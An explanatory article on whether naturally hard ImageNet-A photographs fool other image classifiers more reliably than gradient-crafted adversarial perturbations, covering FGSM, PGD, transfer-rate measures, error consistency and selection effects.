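# Do natural hard photographs fool other image classifiers more reliably than gradient-crafted perturbations?

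## What are natural hard photographs and gradient-crafted perturbations?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dragonfly" or "candle". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions that can have many millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers using labelled examples. Neural networks misclassify some ordinary photographs that people find easy. Someone can also make them misclassify a photograph they would otherwise get right by changing its pixels too slightly for most people to notice. Images of both kinds often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network also fools others, including networks of a different design.

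Most of the work uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that the standard version comes from. This version has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, and each photograph has one label. The organisers collected candidates from Flickr and other search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the intended object. When they rechecked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found five wrong labels. Such mistakes are rare, but they matter in a study of shared errors because a mislabelled photograph counts as a failure for every classifier that identifies it correctly.

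Classifiers with the same basic architecture, or arrangement of layers, form a model family. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet models from seven families. Their accuracy ranged from 41.5%, for a tiny network meant for phones, to 82.7%, so the best model misclassified about one ordinary photograph in six. AlexNet, from 2012, and the VGG networks stack convolutions, layers that slide small filters over the picture, and VGG has many more of them. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes very deep networks trainable; ResNet-50 has 50 layers. Vision transformers, a later family, don't use convolutions.

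For each picture, a network's last step produces one number per class, and these numbers add up to one. Each number is the network's confidence in that class, and the network predicts the class with the highest number. A prediction made with high confidence can still be wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a candle that a ResNet-50 labeled "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

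### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed from a model's gradients to make that model err. The altered images are called "adversarial examples", a term that goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They found that a hardly perceptible change to a correctly classified image could make a network misclassify it, and they searched for the smallest such change with a fairly slow optimisation procedure. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, even ones trained on entirely different pictures.

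The computation starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a picture. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss,

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true class and $p(y \mid x)$ the network's confidence in that class. A confidence of 0.9 in the right class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J$, supplies the direction. It contains one number for every colour value in the picture, and the sign of that number shows whether a slightly higher value would raise the loss or lower it.

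Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. Most studies therefore cap the change to any single colour value at a fixed amount, $\epsilon$. Digital photographs usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an experimenter rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels, so an original value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer, reasoning that people would see such changes as slight noise, if they noticed them at all.

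The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses up the whole allowance in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Every colour value moves by $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the limit $\epsilon$ is eight levels, a value of 120 becomes either 128 or 112.

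Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. The model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight changes the total by $\epsilon m n$. The limit $\epsilon$ stays the same however large the picture is, but the total effect grows with $n$, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In their demonstration, a shift of about one brightness level changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

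FGSM takes little computation but is crude. Kurakin and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs against a network called Inception v3. Even the smallest limits cut the network's accuracy in half, but raising the limit to as much as 32 levels had little further effect. FGSM is crude because it takes its gradient at the original picture, and the gradient changes as the picture does. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried many small steps, taking a fresh gradient at each one and then clipping any colour value that went beyond the limit. Under their rule, a limit of eight levels requires ten steps of one level each.

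Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this repeated method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), and start it from random points within the limit. With the gradient taken at the current picture, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result to the nearest picture within the limit, which for a cap on each colour value amounts to clipping. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss; the loss itself climbs.)

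PGD's results could vary with its random starting point, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 different starting points on each of a handful of test pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and the researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. However, they tested handwritten digits and very small colour images, not ImageNet photographs. They also use PGD as a defence, through adversarial training. The developer perturbs the training pictures with PGD and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed versions, so that the model resists small perturbations.

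### Chosen classes and hidden models

The formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which push a picture away from its true class without specifying where it should end up. On ImageNet, the result can be as minor as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that class, which means replacing $y$ with $t$ and putting a minus sign in front of $\alpha$. Targeted attacks are harder. Su and colleagues found that FGSM produced the chosen class less than 3% of the time at every setting they tried, whereas a repeated version reached high success rates on all 18 models with only ten steps.

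Both kinds of attack need the model's gradients, which an attacker may not have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit images and see its predictions. An attacker without the gradients can try a transfer attack, in which they compute a perturbation on a model they do have, the source model, and then try the finished image on another, the target model. The transfer rate is the share of images misclassified by the source model that the target model also misclassifies. Targeted transfer succeeds only if the target model predicts the particular wrong class that the attacker chose.

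### How ImageNet-A was built

A natural hard photograph is an unaltered photograph that people label correctly and a given classifier gets wrong. Researchers also call it a "natural adversarial example", after the paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues presented ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. They built it by adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the images that a chosen model gets wrong.

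They first chose classes so that any mistake would be a serious one, such as labeling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, such as labeling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. They therefore excluded rare classes, abstract ones such as "spiral", and overlapping ones such as "bee" and "honeycomb". The photographs came from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users identify the animals in one another's pictures, and the team relied on these users' labels and tags. Image search engines would have been a poor source because they rank pictures with neural networks and may give low rankings to the pictures that such networks misclassify.

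The team then filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 classifiers, both trained on all 1,000 classes. It trained one further on the 200 chosen classes and used only the 200 relevant outputs of the other. Both networks classified ten crops, or sections, of every photograph. The team kept a photograph only if both networks misclassified every crop and neither gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

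Some confusions, such as between Persian cat and lynx, appeared far too often, so the team shortlisted at most 15 photographs for each confusion. Finally, people selected by hand the good-quality photographs from the shortlist that clearly showed a single class.

This selection was severe. For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 images from iNaturalist. A basic filter reduced them to 8,925, the shortlist contained 1,452, and 80 went into the test set, about one in a thousand of the original download. That fraction is not ResNet-50's error rate. Hendrycks and colleagues note that they could have taken hundreds more from the shortlist, and the cap on repeated confusions had already removed photographs for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

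A natural hard photograph must be one that people label correctly, and Hendrycks and colleagues had people check that each picture was a valid example of its class. The classes themselves are not unusually difficult. A standard network reaches about 89% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes but does far worse on ImageNet-A.

Some of the pictures are hard because fog or foliage obscures the object. Others are probably hard because of a spurious cue, something that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. For instance, photographs of nails tend to have a wooden background and hummingbirds often appear beside feeders, so a network may associate wood with nails and feeders with hummingbirds. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that relies on the ocean to recognise sharks and then fails on a shark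 lying on sand.

### Only the perturbed image has a correct original

Collins and colleagues also define the two kinds of failure formally. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer and $O(x)$ the answer of an ideal human observer. A natural failure is a real photograph $x$ for which $f(x) \neq O(x)$. A perturbed failure is an image $x + \delta$ for which $f(x + \delta) \neq O(x + \delta)$, where $x$ is a real photograph and $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\epsilon$. Under these definitions, every natural failure is also a perturbed failure with a change of zero. Experimenters avoid this overlap by starting from photographs that the source model classifies correctly. Su and colleagues, for example, exclude misclassified photographs before computing perturbations.

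A perturbed image therefore has a correctly classified original. An experimenter can run the target model on the photograph before and after the change to separate the perturbation's effect from the difficulty of the picture. This check is impossible for a natural hard photograph, which someone picked from a large pool because a model had misclassified it. The best substitute is the baseline error, the target model's error rate on comparable images that nobody has selected or perturbed.

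An attacker computes a perturbation from the gradients of one model, and the procedure doesn't require it to fool any other. The ImageNet-A filter instead selected photographs using only the answers and confidences of two ResNet-50s, so it could not distinguish photographs that are hard for a ResNet-50 from those that are hard for classifiers in general.

The question is whether natural hard photographs that fool one classifier fool others more reliably than adversarial perturbations do. One hypothesis is that both kinds of error transfer between classifiers because of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the data but whose link to the label a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features, which would explain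 why perturbations transfer. Whether these features also explain why the photographs fool multiple classifiers is a separate question.

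## When does a failure count as transferring to another model?

A transfer rate means little without the target model's baseline error. A classifier that misclassifies 40% of ordinary photographs would also misclassify about 40% of the images another model fails on, even if the two models' errors were unrelated. Researchers use several measures of transfer, which can rank the same results differently.

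Raw error is the target model's error rate on the images that fool the source model. Error above baseline is raw error minus the baseline error. Targeted match counts only the failures in which the target model predicts the attacker's chosen class. Nobody chooses a class for an unaltered photograph, so the closest equivalent is the wrong class the source model predicted. Some studies use a looser match. Su and colleagues, for example, counted a targeted transfer as successful if the chosen class was among the target model's top five predictions.

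These invented results for one pair of models show how the measures can diverge:

| Images that fool the source model | Raw error of target | Baseline error | Error above baseline | Same wrong class as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 40% |
| Perturbed versions of easy photographs | 60% | 0% | 60 points | 5% |
| Perturbed versions of difficult photographs | 75% | 35% | 40 points | 10% |

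The perturbed versions of difficult photographs have the highest raw error, but the target model already misclassified 35% of the originals. After subtracting the baseline error, the perturbed versions of easy photographs have higher error than those of difficult ones. The unaltered photographs have the highest targeted match, perhaps only because any classifier would confuse some pairs of classes.

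### Agreement beyond chance

Another way to correct for chance is to compare two models on a whole test set, including the images that both get right. Suppose each model misclassifies 20% of the photographs, and the second misclassifies 70% of those the first gets wrong, as in the table's top row. If their errors were independent, that 70% would be 20%. Both models are then wrong on 14% of all photographs and right on 74%, so they agree on 88%. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

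Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to compare the judgements of two people, rescales the difference. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to the errors of image classifiers:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.88 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.625.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. A kappa of 0 means no more overlap than chance predicts, and a kappa of 1 means the two models fail on exactly the same images. The correction matters most for accurate models because they often agree by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items.

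Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa in terms of copying. For two equally accurate models, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap, if its remaining answers were independent. In the example, a model that copies 62.5% of its answers and otherwise errs at its usual 20% rate will misclassify 70% of the images the other gets wrong.

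Kappa is harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. If one model misclassifies 10% of the images and the other 40%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the worse model also misclassifies every image the better one does. Klein and colleagues also note that kappa is always zero if one of the two models is wrong on every image. It therefore can't be used to compare a filter model with any other model on the filtered set, because the filter model fails on the whole set by construction. Kappa is also noisy; in their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images.

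### How selection raises the transfer rate

None of these measures shows why two models fail on the same photograph. The models may both fail because some photographs are harder than others for every model. A simple calculation shows how much transfer this could produce.

Suppose that each photograph has its own probability $q$ of fooling a randomly chosen model, and that models fail independently once $q$ is fixed. Let $q$ vary between photographs according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, set the average at $a/(a+b)$. The chance that $k$ models all fail on a photograph is $q^k$. Among photographs that have already fooled $k$ models, the next one therefore fails with expected probability

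$$\frac{E[q^{k+1}]}{E[q^k]} = \frac{a+k}{a+b+k}.$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, a model fails on 20% of unselected photographs. It fails on 60% of those that have fooled one other model, 73% of those that have fooled two and 96% of those that have fooled 20. The rate rises because each failure makes it more likely that a photograph belongs to the hard group, not because the photographs change.

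Failures on filtered photographs can therefore transfer at a high rate just because the same photographs are hard for different models. The difficulty could come from fog, an unusual camera angle, a wrong label or a misleading background.

The case of 20 failures loosely resembles ImageNet-A, whose filter required two ResNet-50s to each misclassify ten crops of a photograph. But the crops overlap, and the two networks share an architecture and much of their training data, so their 20 predictions carry much less information than predictions from 20 unrelated models. The 96% is therefore only an illustration. The calculation also treats all models as interchangeable. If ResNets have weaknesses that other families lack, a ResNet filter will also select photographs that exploit those weaknesses, and these will transfer less well to other families.

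The assumed distribution is U-shaped, with most photographs easy for nearly every model and a smaller group hard for nearly every model. ImageNet looks much like this. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran 11 very different models on the validation photographs. Virtually all the models classified 46.0% of the photographs correctly, and virtually all misclassified another 11.5%. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the second group. In a separate experiment on networks with about 69% accuracy, kappa was around 0.7 whether the researchers changed the architecture, the training method or only the random starting values. At that accuracy, a kappa of 0.7 implies that one network fails on about 79% of another's errors on unfiltered photographs.

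When Meding and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest photographs, kappa fell close to zero for many pairs of models. Removing pictures on which all models agree is bound to lower agreement somewhat, but they reply that any two models could still have agreed on the rest. They also showed people pairs of photographs, one easy for networks and one hard, and people identified the easier one 81% of the time. People can evidently see much of the shared difficulty, even in pictures they can label themselves.

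Studies of perturbations usually select in the opposite direction, because they start from photographs that models classify correctly. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) used only photographs that seven models all classified correctly. In the invented example, seven correct answers would lower the next model's expected error from 20% to 2.5%. Comparing raw error rates therefore gives natural hard photographs an advantage unrelated to how gradients work, because they come from the difficult end of the range and perturbed photographs come mostly from the easy end.

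### What two published rates must have in common

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and found no standard way of evaluating them. Differences in procedure can change a transfer rate considerably even if the models and the attack stay the same.

Before counting transferred failures, researchers need to account for the errors each model already makes on ordinary photographs. For ImageNet-A, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes as the baseline. For perturbations, researchers can discard the photographs that the target model already got wrong, as *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026)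 does. However, doing this separately for each model leaves each with a different set of pictures, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) acknowledges. Using only photographs that all the models classify correctly avoids this problem, but the set shrinks quickly as models are added. Of the 1,000 photographs that Su and colleagues checked, only 327 were classified correctly by all 18 models.

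Studies also use different denominators for the transfer rate. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 photographs, 600 of them fool the source model, and 300 of those 600 also fool the target. If none of the other 400 fools the target, the transfer rate is 50% among successful attacks but 30% among all attempts. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) divides by only the attacks that fooled the source model, on photographs that both models had classified correctly. Su and colleagues kept failed attacks in the denominator. The choice hardly matters for an attack that nearly always fools its source model, but it matters for a weak one. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, one-step FGSM fooled its source model, a ResNet-50, only 49.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a version that repeats the step.

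Papers define failure differently. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) counts any change in the target model's prediction as a success for the attacker, which would include a change from a wrong answer to the right one.

Perturbation size affects both how often an attack transfers and what a transfer shows. A limit of 16/255 was long the usual choice, but *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift to 8/255 and even 4/255 because strong attacks had made the larger limit too easy. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a large untargeted perturbation may damage the picture enough that many models fail without sharing any particular weakness. They recommend a limit of 4/255 for untargeted attacks. They also test targeted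 attacks at 16/255, since general damage is unlikely to produce one chosen class. Targeted attacks at 4/255 almost never transferred in their tests.

Ozbulak and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes, which use no gradients, to their photographs, within the same limit of about 38 brightness levels that they allowed for one of their attacks. The predicted class changed for 49% of the photographs on at least one of the seven models. Some of the apparent transfer at such a large limit could therefore come from the models' general sensitivity to image changes. Transfer rates also depend on how resistant the target model is, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues sometimes divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack computed directly on the target.

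Models may also require images of different sizes. For example, *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used 299 by 299 pixels for Inception v3 and 224 by 224 for three other networks. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can spoil a finely tuned perturbation. Su and colleagues found that it significantly lowered transfer, so they cropped larger images and added a white border to smaller ones. Resizing should matter less for ImageNet-A photographs, because the classifier used to select them had to misclassify each one on ten different crops.

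The number of classes also changes the baseline. Random guessing is right 0.5% of the time with ImageNet-A's 200 classes and 0.1% with all 1,000. More importantly, an untargeted attack on all 1,000 classes can succeed by causing minor confusions that ImageNet-A's classes largely exclude. On ordinary photographs, a ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% across all 1,000 classes, more than twice the usual error rate on the 200.

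### The choice of starting photographs

Ozbulak and colleagues studied how much transfer depends on the starting photographs, using AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. All seven models correctly classified the same 19,025 of the 50,000 validation photographs, or about 38%. The researchers attacked these photographs with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a small overall change. Each attack aimed for a random wrong class on its source model, but any wrong answer from another model counted as a transfer.

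Seven models form 42 ordered pairs of source and target. For 3,445 of the photographs, no perturbed version transferred between any pair. About 1,213 photographs produced more than 25 successful transfers each.

Many studies use only 1,000 photographs, so Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 at random and repeated the draw 10,000 times. For PGD images computed on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L, the transfer rate averaged 44.7% but ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% across draws. They warn that random samples can lead to conflicting results.

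The warning is fair, but the gap is between the two most extreme of 10,000 draws. A rate of 44.7% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws should lie almost four standard errors from the average, so sampling error explains nearly all of the gap. Most draws would land within about three points of the average.

Selecting photographs non-randomly had a much larger effect. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the photographs by the ratio of a model's second-highest confidence to its highest. A ratio near one means that the model almost chose another class. PGD images made from the 10% of photographs with the highest ratios transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L 72.8% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for the 10% with the lowest ratios. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the averages were 44.2% and 3.8%.

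Each of these photographs had received the required seven correct answers. This requirement ensures that the target model classified the original correctly, but models may still classify some originals correctly by a smaller margin than others. Shared difficulty can therefore raise the transfer rate of perturbations too, because a picture that several models only just classify correctly needs little change to fool them all.

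### Do filtered sets penalise models that resemble the filter?

A filter that keeps one model's mistakes may produce a test set that is unfairly hard for that model and related models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on four English-language datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using each of 18 language models in turn as the filter. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples, removed the examples these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process on the rest.

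Models built on the same pretrained network as the filter fell several places in the accuracy ranking, except for the weakest, which stayed at the bottom. The order of the other models also changed with the filter. In the two datasets with individual human labels, stronger filters kept more examples that people disagreed on, so some of the difficulty may have come from ambiguous or wrong labels.

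In the same experiments, filtering with stronger models generally made the sets harder for all the models, including unrelated ones. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. Phang and colleagues add that some changes in the models' ranking are to be expected when scores are so close together.

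Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar reply for images, since ImageNet-A also fools models that weren't used in the filtering, both weaker and stronger than ResNet-50. Ambiguity is probably also a smaller problem with ImageNet-A, because people checked every photograph and the team estimates human accuracy at about 90%.

Taori and colleagues nevertheless found that the filter clearly affected how models scored. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among models with higher ordinary accuracy, each extra percentage point came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The researchers conclude that filtering can create tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

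The weaker models in their comparison were not all ResNets, so a quirk of one architecture cannot be the whole explanation. The bend in the curve is consistent with the filter setting a level of difficulty that weaker models cannot reach and stronger ones increasingly can. A transfer rate from ImageNet-A therefore depends heavily on whether the target model is more or less accurate than ResNet-50. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model to measure how hard a filtered set is. For transfer, results from its close relatives should also be reported separately, because an average that includes them would overstate how well the photographs fool unrelated models.

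## How often do natural hard photographs fool other models?

Every photograph in ImageNet-A fooled both of the ResNet-50 networks used to select it, so another model's error rate on the set is also the rate at which the photographs transfer to that model. In the 2021 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report results for more than two dozen networks trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. Such networks usually misclassify 10% or less of the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

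| Target model | Design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | Same as the filter | 2.17% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | Deeper ResNet | 6.05% | 94.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | Modified ResNet | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| AlexNet | Older convolutional network | 1.77% | 98.2% |
| VGG-16 | Older convolutional network | 2.63% | 97.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | Other convolutional network | 2.16% | 97.8% |
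| DeiT-tiny | Small vision transformer | 7.25% | 92.8% |
| DeiT-base | Larger vision transformer | 28.2% | 71.8% |

The newly trained ResNet-50 has the same design as the filter but started from different random values. It recognised 2.17% of the photographs, not far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Very little of the difficulty therefore depends on the filter networks' particular parameter values.

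Transfer to other convolutional designs was about as high. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer's output to many later layers, is the fairest comparison because its accuracy on ordinary photographs is close to ResNet-50's, and the two are practically tied on ImageNet-A. If the filter had mostly collected photographs that exploit a weakness peculiar to ResNets, DenseNet-121 should have done better. AlexNet and VGG-16 are weaker evidence because they also make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. A network related to the filter can also do better than an unrelated one. Res2Net-152, a ResNet with redesigned blocks, recognised ten times as many photographs as DenseNet-121.

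The transformers did better than most of the convolutional networks, but their architecture may not be the only reason. DeiT-small reached 19.1% accuracy, compared with 14.6% for a Res2Net with a similar number of parameters. But DeiT-small was trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that Mixup alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 6.6%.

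Subtracting a baseline error of 10% leaves about 88 percentage points of error for the new ResNet-50 and 62 for DeiT-base. So in 2021, the photographs transferred very well to every model family in the comparison.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this result was not guaranteed. They cite work on text in which the errors of BERT, a language model from Google, did not reliably transfer to GPT-1, a weaker model from OpenAI. But filters for text usually remove only the easiest examples, whereas the ImageNet-A filter kept only the hardest, so the difference in transfer may have little to do with whether the data are text or images. In text experiments by Phang and colleagues, stronger filters did make the datasets harder for unrelated models.

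### Newer models recognise most of the photographs

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites one exception, a network called EfficientNet-L2, which had already reached 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A with the help of a very large collection of extra pictures.

Vision-language models have since made such scores common. These models learn from pictures paired with text and classify a picture by comparing its internal representation with those of the class names. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested an early one, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, in *ImageNet-Hard*. It recognised 71.28% of ImageNet-A, a transfer rate of only 28.7%. ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained without text, had a transfer rate of 90.4%. The two models are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 75.03% and 75.75%, so baseline error cannot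 explain a gap that large. The most likely reasons are model size and training data.

In 2025 the transfer rates of the largest models fell below 10%. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A for its largest model and 90.5% for the largest version of Google's SigLIP 2. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports 85.5% for that model's image network.

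Small models still misclassify many of the photographs. The smallest SigLIP 2 model that Bolya and colleagues tested recognised 55.0% of them, and the next size up recognised 84.3%. The two models differed by only about five points on ordinary ImageNet, at 78.2% and 83.1%. The larger model also received larger pictures, 384 pixels wide instead of 224, which probably helps with small objects.

The largest Perception Encoder misclassifies 7.4% of ImageNet-A, or about 555 photographs, so its error can exceed its baseline on the same 200 classes by at most 7.4 points. Its accuracy of 92.6% is slightly higher than the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for humans. Some of the model's errors may be due to the photographs rather than the model. Li and colleagues had volunteers review the set and discarded 127 photographs that contained objects from several classes or that the volunteers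 couldn't recognise even when they knew the label. If the model fails on all 127, they make up nearly a quarter of its errors.

The high scores may also be inflated. ImageNet-A came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warn that training pictures collected from the internet may have a similar origin. A model that saw some of the photographs in training, perhaps with a caption naming the object, would have an unfair advantage. None of these studies measured the size of this effect.

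The photographs therefore did "transfer reliably" to the networks people commonly trained on ImageNet around 2021, but they do not to the large vision-language models of 2025. The photographs and their source models are the same in both cases, so the transfer rate cannot depend on the photographs alone.

### How far do ordinary errors overlap?

The ImageNet-A results come from severely filtered photographs. Comparing them with how often models share errors on photographs not selected for difficulty helps show how much the filtering increases shared errors.

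In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to much more accurate networks. Across the 2,145 pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of photographs, compared with 62% for models that err independently.

These figures yield a rough transfer rate. If two models have error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and agree in this sense on a share $\eta$ of the photographs, then

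$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2 + \eta - 1}{2}.$$

The 66 models had an average error rate of 24.4%. If two models both have this error rate and $\eta = 0.85$, both are wrong on 16.9% of photographs. The transfer rate is then about 69% (16.9/24.4), or 45 points above baseline. This estimate treats every pair as average, but it is consistent with the 79% implied by the somewhat higher agreement that Meding and colleagues measured among less accurate networks.

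An ordinary error thus transfers about 70% of the time, while ImageNet-A photographs transferred to similar networks more than 90% of the time. The selection calculation in the previous section would predict a rise of that size for a filter that requires many failures.

Mania and colleagues also consider a simple model in which some photographs are easy for every network and the networks err independently on the rest. To match the figures above, 65% of photographs would have to be easy and each network would have to miss 69% of the others. Practically no photograph would then fool all 66 models, but 4.7% did, so a core of photographs is much harder than the rest.

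The share of photographs that every network misclassifies is larger among similar networks. Meding and colleagues trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 that differed in, for example, training method and data order. All 13 misclassified the same 14.3% of the validation photographs. Their average error rate was about 31%, so nearly half of the photographs that fooled a typical network also fooled all the others.

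#### Errors transfer more easily from strong models to weak ones

Averages over pairs of models hide the difference between how often photographs that fool the stronger model also fool the weaker one and how often the reverse happens. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examines how often a weaker model gets a photograph right when a stronger one gets it wrong. As the stronger model's accuracy increased, it tended to get right a larger share of the photographs that the weaker model got right.

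Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, saw the same pattern during training. They trained 27 ResNet-50s and 22 AlexNets on ImageNet and recorded which photographs each network had learned at each stage. The ResNet-50s first learned the photographs that the AlexNets learned, then learned others.

How often errors transfer between two models can depend heavily on the direction. The final error rates in that study were 24% for ResNet-50 and 45% for AlexNet. If AlexNet failed on every photograph that ResNet-50 failed on, 100% of ResNet-50's errors would transfer to AlexNet, but only 53% of AlexNet's would transfer to ResNet-50. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is unsurprising that they often fool AlexNet and VGG-16, and that they fool increasingly strong models less and less often.

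Hacohen and colleagues also scored each training photograph by how early and how consistently networks of one design classified it correctly. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50s, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Networks trained on separate random parts of a dataset also learned the test pictures in nearly the same order.

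Pictures that are hard for neural networks aren't necessarily hard for every learning program. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned pictures in a quite different order. On a set of very small colour pictures, the correlation between its order and the neural networks' order was only 0.35. Neural networks also stopped sharing an order when Hacohen and colleagues gave them certain artificial data, such as striped patches that differed in angle and colour. The shared difficulty seems to arise from the way neural networks learn natural pictures, though the experiments don't identify what the networks learn.

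Wrong labels make the overlap between two strong models' errors look larger than it is. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), a large SigLIP 2 model scored 85.0% on the original ImageNet validation set and 92.9% on a cleaned version, so about half of its apparent errors disappeared with better labels.

### Filtering again with a stronger model

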